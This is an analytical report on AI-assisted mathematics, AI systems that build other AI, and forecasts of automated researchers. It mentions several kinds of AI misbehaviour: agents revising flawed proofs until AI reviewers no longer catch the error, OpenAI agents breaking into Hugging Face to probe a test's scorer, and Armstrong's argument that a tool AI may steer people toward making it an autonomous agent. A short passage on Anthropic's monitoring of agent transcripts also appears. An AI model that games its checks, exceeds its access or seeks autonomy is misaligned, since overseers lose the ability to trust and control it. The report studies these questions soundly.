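Marc Lackenby, an early user, asked the system about a problem in group theory from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of open questions. The system wrote a proof, and one of its own reviewers found a flaw. Lackenby read the rejected draft, admired its strategy and saw how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof. He thinks it works best for someone who knows the area, which suggests that his own expertise contributed to the result.

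The AI reviewers are a weak substitute for Lean. Sometimes an agent can't repair its argument and keeps revising it until the reviewers no longer notice the error, whereas Lean would keep rejecting the bad step. At other times the agents never agree, and their reasoning gets worse with each round.

### Which FrontierMath scores are comparable

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, created FrontierMath to test AI systems on problems harder than those in the Olympiad. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an account by one of FrontierMath's problem-setters, reports that AI systems solved 2 percent of the problems at first and that people expected them to stay below 5 percent for years. Within months they reached 10 to 25 percent, so Epoch commissioned Tier 4, a set of problems each the size of a short research project.

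| System | Tier 4 problems | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best system at launch, July 2025 | Original 50 | About 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original set | 19% |
| AI co-mathematician, May 2026 | 48 of the original 50 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected set of 43 | 97.6% |

The first three scores come from essentially the same problems. Epoch ran the co-mathematician's test without letting the developers see the questions, and the system solved 23. Zheng and colleagues credit its parallel workstreams, reviews and tools for the improvement over Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on. But Epoch's usual tests limit how many tokens a model can use, while the co-mathematician had no such limit and up to 48 hours per problem. Many teams of agents no longer outperform a single model when it gets the same amount of computing, so some of the gain probably came from the extra computing.

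Astra was tested on a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which Epoch released in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. If errors were equally common in Tier 4, they affected about 20 of the 48 problems that the co-mathematician attempted, and it may have lost marks for some correct answers. We therefore can't tell from the two percentages how much better Astra is. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

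Epoch grades only the final answer to each FrontierMath problem. It can do this automatically because the person who set the problem knows the answer, which nobody does for an open problem.

### Erdős problems and forgotten papers

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and a website tracks which ones are still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes the subsequent retreat from the claim.

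Finding those papers was still useful, as Don Swanson's reading about fish oil was. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini traced a solution to another Erdős problem to an offhand remark in a 1981 paper.

Newer results go beyond searching. In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, other researchers have already built on it. The ten further results in that announcement had a more mixed reception. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. A proof checker can't detect this problem, because it checks only whether each step is valid.

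### What a proof checker verifies

Lean has a small core program that checks whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and theorems it has already accepted. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how. A general model can fail a hundred times, and if its next proof passes, that proof is at least as reliable as one by a careful mathematician. A reader can skip the proof and read only the statement and the definitions it uses.

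Those parts still need a careful reader. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect cube, because there are no such primes. In a research paper, an impossible assumption like this might be hidden three definitions deep. A formal statement can also be true and interesting but easier to prove than the original problem. In November 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle found a Lean proof of an easier version of Erdős problem 124.

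This risk grows when one model writes both the formal statement and the proof, since it can change the question without anyone noticing. It would help to have a person, or at least a different system, write the statement before the search begins. DeepMind did this for AlphaProof at the Olympiad by having people translate the problems by hand. The hand translation looked like a handicap for the AI, but it also settled in advance what the AI had to prove.

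Lean also can't say whether a theorem matters. It will verify a new multiplication table as readily as an answer to a century-old question.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that such a flow can break down.

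International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and that another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. The result is impressive for a team of agents, but OpenAI hasn't shown what a single agent could do with the same amount of computing.

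Mathematicians think the proof is technically correct but have learned little from its 166 pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans", though he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. He and others wanted new ways to understand fluids, which a Lean certificate doesn't provide.

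The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet awarded the prize. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported in October that the institute had called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof needs examination. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI says it won't claim the money.

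There is also a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on related equations, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this but acknowledges that they were the first to solve a separate problem about the forced Euler equations.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and each result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

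Reading the manuscripts takes more work. At five working days each, one expert would need about 16 years to read all 722. Hundreds of experts could share the work, but few people are qualified to judge any particular paper, and OpenAI could produce another batch before they finished. The list of abstracts alone is about 40 pages long.

About 156 of the 372 main results (42 percent) came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the other 216 or so results depended on human readers or later formalisation.

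Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one paper's argument. The other two had used a construction from that paper. The company also revised 14 others, some for faults in the proofs and at least one for an outdated citation. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was verified in Lean.

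The rate in Buzzard's sample is well below the overall rate, perhaps because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, covers some areas of number theory poorly. General models may soon fill such gaps. On one recent project, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, while people took nine years to write Mathlib's 2.3 million lines.

By late November, people had found few errors relative to the size of the release, partly because they had read little of it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

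Asking another language model doesn't settle whether a proof is correct. Melissa Lee of Monash University, writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), showed one of the most prominent results to ChatGPT, which called it "a serious hallucination". That assessment might be right or wrong, and someone would have to read the proof to find out.

The release contains some evidence of integration across fields. Roman Sauer developed a technique for replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that OpenAI's model used it on two problems that "could not be farther apart". Rohin Shah suspected that the borders between fields partly reflect what one person can learn, and he would expect a broader system to find this kind of connection. OpenAI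 told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent and one prompt, which would mean that a general model made the connection without a team of specialists. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat OpenAI's claim as unverified until others can use the model.

### Why the checker gained value

AlphaProof specialized in finding proofs, and general models now do that well enough to replace it in many uses. Lean checks proofs, but it is not an AI system and does not find them by itself. It has become more valuable because general models produce many more arguments than people can read, and some of those arguments are wrong.

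Suppose a model produces 100 proofs, of which 80 are correct. An expert needs five days to read a proof but only half a day to check a formal statement. Without a proof checker such as Lean, she spends 500 days reading all 100 to find the correct ones, or more than six days per correct proof. If the model can formalise all 80, Lean rejects the other 20 and she spends only 40 days checking statements. The saving shrinks if the statements are long or if many correct proofs are too hard to formalise.

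The checker may still be needed as models improve. If a theorem depends on 50 results, each 99 percent likely to be right, and the errors are independent, there is only about a 61 percent chance that all 50 are right. OpenAI's sign error is a small example of how one mistake can spread. With Lean, a system can build on earlier theorems that nobody has read, so people don't have to review each proof partway through a long project. People are then needed mainly to choose the problems, check the statements and try to understand what the system has found.

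This arrangement may be enough for people who need a correct theorem, but those who want to understand why it is true still have to read the proof.

### Fields with no such checker

Theoretical physics is close to mathematics, but a valid calculation in physics can still describe nothing real. *Physics Letters B* published an article based on work by GPT-5, which the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim eventually concluded was nonsense. *Theoretical Physics Slop*, a post on Columbia University's mathematics site, quotes his warning about papers that pass peer review "because they look technically correct". Lean could have confirmed the algebra, but not that the equations tested what the article claimed.

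Other fields have partial checkers. Programmers can run tests, which catch errors only in the cases they cover. Chip designers can prove that a circuit meets its specification, though the specification may be wrong. Biologists can run experiments, which can expose mistakes that reading would not reveal, but each experiment may take months. General models will probably be easiest to trust where the check is quick and complete. They may also improve fastest there, since a reliable check can supply the reward for training, as Lean did for AlphaProof.

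Problems that cross several fields tend to be hard to check as a whole, because people often haven't agreed on what would count as a right answer. Some parts are easier to check. If a minister is choosing flood defences, a program can confirm that a plan stays within budget and that the simulated water stays below the top of the wall. Somebody still has to judge whether the simulation is any good and decide whose farmland should flood first.

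## AI research: systems that build other AI systems

AI research can be partly checked automatically. A developer who changes a model can run it on a benchmark and often learn within hours whether the score went up. AI systems can use the same check, so they can try many changes to other AI systems without asking a person to judge each one. The question about general systems therefore also includes whether AI systems that build other AI systems produce generalists or specialists.

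### Cheap specialists that soon go out of date

Drexler expected a collection of AI services, including one that develops new services, "both narrow and broad". He leaned towards narrow services because he thought the best way to build broad abilities was to combine well-focused ones.

Automation should make specialist systems cheaper to build. In the invented figures for commercial language tasks, tuning a small specialist cost $50,000 and saved 0.9 cents per call, so it paid for itself after about 5.6 million calls. If an AI system did the tuning for $500, about 56,000 calls would recover the cost, which a busy office might make in a year.

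But automated research would improve the generalist as well. If both kinds of system became ten times cheaper to run, the saving would fall to 0.09 cents a call, and the $500 specialist would need about 560,000 calls to pay for itself. Specialists also become outdated quickly, as researchers found when they compared BloombergGPT with GPT-4. If a better general model makes each specialist obsolete after six months, the $50,000 specialist needs about 30,000 calls a day to pay for itself, even at the original saving of 0.9 cents a call. If better models arrive every three months, it needs about 60,000. Cheaper tuning would offset this, but somebody would still have to test every replacement, and for tasks with no automatic check that means paying people to supply the right answers.

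Drexler's picture also includes a general system, because a system that can build a specialist for any task on request handles many kinds of task, including ones nobody planned for. Drexler himself regarded a general ability to develop new capabilities as equivalent to general intelligence. A company could therefore use only specialists in its daily work and still depend on a general system to make them.

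### What automated searches have built

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) describes an early search of this kind. A general model, called the meta-agent, writes a short program that defines how often a new agent calls a language model, what instructions it gives the model, and how it combines the answers. The meta-agent tests the program on sample questions, saves it with its score in an archive, and consults the archive when it writes the next program.

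The researchers then tested the best designs on other tasks and models. Agents that the search found on one set of mathematics problems also beat the hand-designed agents on other mathematics sets, reading comprehension and a mixed set of exam questions. Designs chosen for how well they solved visual puzzles with GPT-3.5 also worked with GPT-4 and two Claude models.

So a search aimed at one kind of problem found designs that were partly general. That isn't very surprising, because each design was a way of using a general model, and a step like criticising a first draft can help with many kinds of question. Some of the designs' advantage may also come from extra computing, since they may call the model many times, and other teams of agents lost much of their lead once a single model got the same amount of computing.

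*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) reports less encouraging results. A meta-agent did worse when shown all its earlier designs than when shown none, although an evolutionary approach did better. The agents it designed also behaved much alike, so there was little to gain from combining several of them. This fits poorly with Drexler's model, which needs services that are good at different things.

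El and colleagues also asked when automated design is worth paying for. The answer depends on a simple division:

break-even number of examples = cost of the search / saving per example

A search that costs $300 and saves 2 cents per example would break even at 15,000 examples. The total cost was lower than for human-designed agents on only two of the datasets tested, and only above 15,000 examples. On the others, the improvement didn't justify the cost of the search at any scale.

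Newer searches change more than an agent's instructions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list several, including these:

| Project | What the AI system changes | Which changes it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code of a coding agent, including its own | Those that score well on programming tests |
| AIDE2 | The tools and instructions in an automated experiment loop | Those that score better on separate benchmarks |
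| Autoresearch | Training code for a small language model | Those that lower the model's error or save computing |
| Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher | Methods for training a strong model with a weaker one's help | Those that improve the strong model |

The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on one set of programming problems from 20 to 50 percent. But people chose the tests, and parts of the search procedure stayed fixed. In all four projects, people also decided what kind of system the search would improve, so none of the searches was free to end in either one general system or a set of specialists.

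The last row is the work of what Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers. The problem they worked on is how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to label the examples. Researchers measure success as the share of a performance gap that the training recovers:

(strong model's score after training − weak model's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

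Two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model gets when it trains on correct labels, while nine agents recovered 97 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If those two scores were 60 and 80, the humans would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents' lead is large, but this problem suits them well because a program can score every attempt.

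OpenAI has gone beyond experiments and used AI to help build a product. In July 2026 it said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that Luna's 81-page system card doesn't mention this help. Luna is also a general model, built because OpenAI wanted a cheaper one to sell, so here one generalist helped to build another.

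### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

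Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic derived these figures from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. If a model overrated its own contribution, the 26 percent would be too high, but the change since February would be less affected if the same model had rated both months in the same way.

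At Anthropic, people already do very little of the work of monitoring AI agents. About 30,000 agents were running at any time on its most-used internal platform. Automatic monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. People still do much of the checking in code review, and they have become the slowest part of that process. The Next Web reports that Anthropic cites Amdahl's law to explain this.

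OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures use rather than output, because an agent can spend a day on something a person would finish in an hour, or the reverse.

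OpenAI's figures on success are more useful. It reports that its agents' success rate on tasks set by its researchers rose between January and July. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the priorities and choose which results to pursue. An AI classifier also judged these outcomes, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He and OpenAI may disagree partly because they count different tasks.

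According to OpenAI's account, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers who were stuck on another team's software. Attendance has fallen, one team has stopped holding sessions, and researchers post fewer questions in the main help channel. Coding agents seem to have taken over some of the integration work of passing knowledge between specialists, though these specialists were people rather than AI systems.

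### An outside look at the speed-up

In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic later gave METR much better access, and from mid-August to late October its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

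The main public evidence is a benchmark index that was growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

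The 26 percent of work that Claude leads can't explain a doubling alone. If that share took no time and the rest went at its old speed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. For a doubling, the other 74 percent would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. This estimate is rough because it treats shares of work as shares of time, but it is consistent with what Anthropic's staff told METR, which is that most of the gain comes from AI assisting people rather than working autonomously.

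Staff who used the newest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into answering informal polls, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if a programmer writes code 12 times as fast, the extra code may just wait for review.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that this is a drawback but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential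 RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, because the change shows up in unreleased ones.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast. However, METR thought the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A bigger worry is METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

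### Two research questions without a score

Nobody can write a program that scores every attempt at original research. Reproductions of published work are much easier to grade. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20 percent of published results on one benchmark in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. Many forecasts of explosive progress, including one by Cunningham and colleagues (2026), predict that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test whether agents could handle original research, which is harder than reproducing results.

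They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and access to graphics processors and the web. The papers' original authors graded the results on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

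The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, though the researchers had to fix one fault in the software that ran them. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The problem was the agents' judgement. They started with ideas much like the original authors' but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each agent also had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision and found many of the faults that the authors later criticised. But the reviewer listed those faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. They also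 gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The agents had nearly all the relevant criticism but failed to combine it into a decision about what to do next. Kosmos, the biology system, was also weakest at interpreting and combining its findings.

Rerunning one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures. However, two papers are a tiny sample, the graders knew an AI system had written the submissions, and newer models have since surpassed both of those tested.

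These rejections don't contradict METR's estimate, because a laboratory can improve its models quickly if people choose the direction and agents do the engineering and the measurable tuning. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development needs open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-specified scores. If it is mostly raising scores, agents with poor research judgement could still do most of the work.

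### A tool that recommends becoming an agent

In all this work, people decided what to build. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that an AI system built only to give advice might still push for a different design. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the tool itself, which is intelligent and perhaps able to improve itself, so for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. The plan might not make this explicit. It could have that effect as a by-product, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

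In the discussion below the essay, one commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite "and stop" would stop. The reply, which seems right, was that a tool can output a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent. Another commenter pointed out that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. But Google Maps chooses only among routes, while Armstrong's tool chooses among all feasible plans, including plans about AI systems.

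His argument also depends on how the tool scores its plans. Suppose a company asks for the best way to cut a warehouse's heating bill, and the tool compares three options:

| Plan | Yearly saving, after costs | After allowing for a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Staff adjust the heating on the tool's advice | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| The tool runs the heating itself | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| The company buys a simple automatic controller | $98,000 | $68,000 |

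The last column assumes each automatic plan carries a 1 percent chance of a fault costing $3 million. The company should keep its staff in charge if that risk is included. Otherwise, it should automate, but with the cheap controller rather than the tool. Armstrong assumes the tool is the best agent available for the job, which is plausible for running a company but much less so for running a boiler.

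A commenter describes a machine with one module for type-A problems and another for type-B problems. When someone asks it to solve a type-A problem as cheaply as possible, it sells the type-B module. A planner with one goal may therefore have a reason to become narrower. Armstrong's argument is about autonomy, and it favours a general system only when the goal needs one.

### Instructed, selected or wanted

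An AI system might build a general system that combines the work of specialist ones because someone told it to, because it tried several designs and that one worked best, or because it wanted such a system to exist.

There is plenty of evidence that general models can help build other general models on request. Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to help build the next ones, and the models now do a large part of the work. Their success is only weak evidence of what they would choose to build.

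The evidence for selection is mixed. The meta-agent's designs for mathematics were also useful elsewhere, which favours general designs. In Qi and colleagues' market of agents, the specialists outcompeted a generalist that had all their tools. But in both cases the experimenters had fixed much of the choice. A better test would give an automated developer a stream of varied, unpredictable tasks and a budget that had to cover building, testing and running its systems. If it kept choosing a general coordinating model when specialists were just as easy to build, that would be good evidence that the tasks themselves create the selection pressure.

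It is harder to tell whether a system wants to build generalists, because one that prefers them behaves just like one that builds a generalist to finish its task. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied showed little sign of seeking more than their task required. They left over half of their model budget unspent despite encouragement to use it, and the researchers found no significant cheating.

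OpenAI's agents did go beyond their assigned task when they broke into Hugging Face in July. METR investigated and judged in August that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. That is closer to Armstrong's mechanism, in which a system takes drastic steps towards a goal somebody gave it, than to a lasting preference for general systems. An experimenter could test for such a preference by making a specialist clearly better for the assigned task and checking whether the AI system still built a generalist.

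## Forecasts of when general integrating systems will arrive

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of when general systems will take over combining specialist results. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, lists questions on when AGI will arrive, who will build it and whether people will be extinct five years later, but none on this. Forecasters have considered the choice between general and specialised systems since at least 2020, when *Does generality pay*, the essay that proposed comparing GPT-3 with its rivals on price, called it an open question. The debate since then has been much more about which kind will win than about when.

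Forecasts of related developments, including general AI, automated programmers and automated researchers, range from 2027 to 2050. The dates differ partly because the forecasters disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they are predicting different events.

### A system that must be "unified"

The closest substitute is a question that Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put to Metaculus's forecasters. An earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, gives four tests that a single system has to pass:

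- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs
- score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten past exams in its training data
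- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or name objects in the game. This requirement is meant to exclude anything "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above".

That wording fits merging much better than coordination. A general model might pass the first three tests itself, call a specialist program to play the game, and then describe what the program did. It isn't clear whether that would count, and in a dispute the question's author and two AI experts would vote on it. The nanobody project and Robin both worked by coordination, so a system that coordinates specialists well could fail a test that a worse integrator passes.

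The four tests are also separate. Nothing a system learns from the exam helps it explore the game, and it never has to combine results from two tests into one decision. A system could pass all four and still be poor at weighing a chemist's evidence against a toxicologist's.

Here is how the median forecast has moved, according to dated copies of Metaculus pages.

| Date of copy | Median forecast | Time left |
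|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

Over one year, the forecast date slipped by slightly more than a year. It then moved nearly twelve months closer in a single quarter. Changes this large make the forecast a poor basis for planning, though it is still a useful record of opinion.

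In the October copy, the middle half of the probability ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, so a quarter of the probability lay on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated their answers. Others may think an existing system would pass all four tests if someone ran them. The Loebner contest no longer runs, so the date may depend partly on when someone organises the demonstration.

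Metaculus also has a harder question, on the "first general AI system", with a median of 8 November 2030, down from June 2033 a year earlier. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the criteria, again requires a single unified system. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to identify it as an AI, and have enough robotic skill to assemble a model car from instructions. A system could combine all of a laboratory's results without robotic skill, although that skill matters for the laboratory work itself, where people still do the pipetting.

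Both questions therefore require more than integration in some ways and less in others. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* covers a 2022 forecasting tournament with a similar question. It notes that human-level machine intelligence has to outperform people at every task, whereas AI could transform the economy while people still do some tasks better. A general integrator could likewise be useful long before any AI outperformed people at every task.

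### Automated coders and automated researchers

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts milestones in AI research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI system so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company could reach this point and still keep every engineer to check the code.

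The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. It had just pushed them back at the start of 2026, when Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, reported a forecast of the early 2030s for fully autonomous programming. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their August forecasts were slightly earlier again.

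The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

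Lifland and his co-authors moved their forecasts because of METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which implies that AI multiplies the company's pace by about 1.7. That puts a lot of weight on one estimate with a wide margin of error. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

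Since August, the group's forecasts have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, and the November date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption matters because there were pauses at the leading laboratories over the summer. Someone who wants to know when the system will actually exist has to add their own guess about further pauses.

OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a date it repeated in *Research acceleration* (2026). When the company first announced the goal in October 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously, and Sam Altman said the company might fail completely at the goal. The target indicates what OpenAI is trying to do and perhaps how it will spend its money, but it isn't a median forecast, and OpenAI has not attached a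 probability to it.

A paper by more than 20 researchers gives a similar date using a different method. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026), some tentative extrapolations in the paper point to AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.

None of these milestones requires a system to combine results from several sciences. They matter here mainly because an automated researcher could work on building integrators for other fields. It would still need those fields' data and would often have to wait much longer than in AI research to learn whether a change had helped.

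### Where time horizons come in

Most of the dates around 2028 depend at least partly on time horizons. METR measures or estimates how long a set of software tasks would each take a skilled person, then runs AI models on them. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. Forecasters extend the trend in time horizons to the length they think the milestone needs.

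Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Suppose "months-long" means three months of one person's work, or about 500 hours. If horizons double every D months, the wait is

D × log₂(500 / 12) ≈ 5.4 × D.

If the doubling time D is 4 months, close to what the AI Futures Project uses, the horizon reaches 500 hours in late 2027. If D is 7 months, roughly the average from 2019 to 2025, it reaches 500 hours in spring 2029. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would move the date up to mid-2027.

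The starting point is uncertain too, since the 95 percent confidence interval on that 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, the low end gives spring 2028 and the high end gives early 2027. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that METR has often had to guess how long people would take on them, and that the best models now complete nearly all of the suite. In May METR said that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. In January Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by early March she felt this was much too conservative.

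The forecaster also has to choose the time horizon that an automated coder would need. In April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of this horizon, at 80 percent reliability, from three years of work to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by more than six months. By August the group doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder, and preferred another method.

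That method uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The AI Futures Project assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

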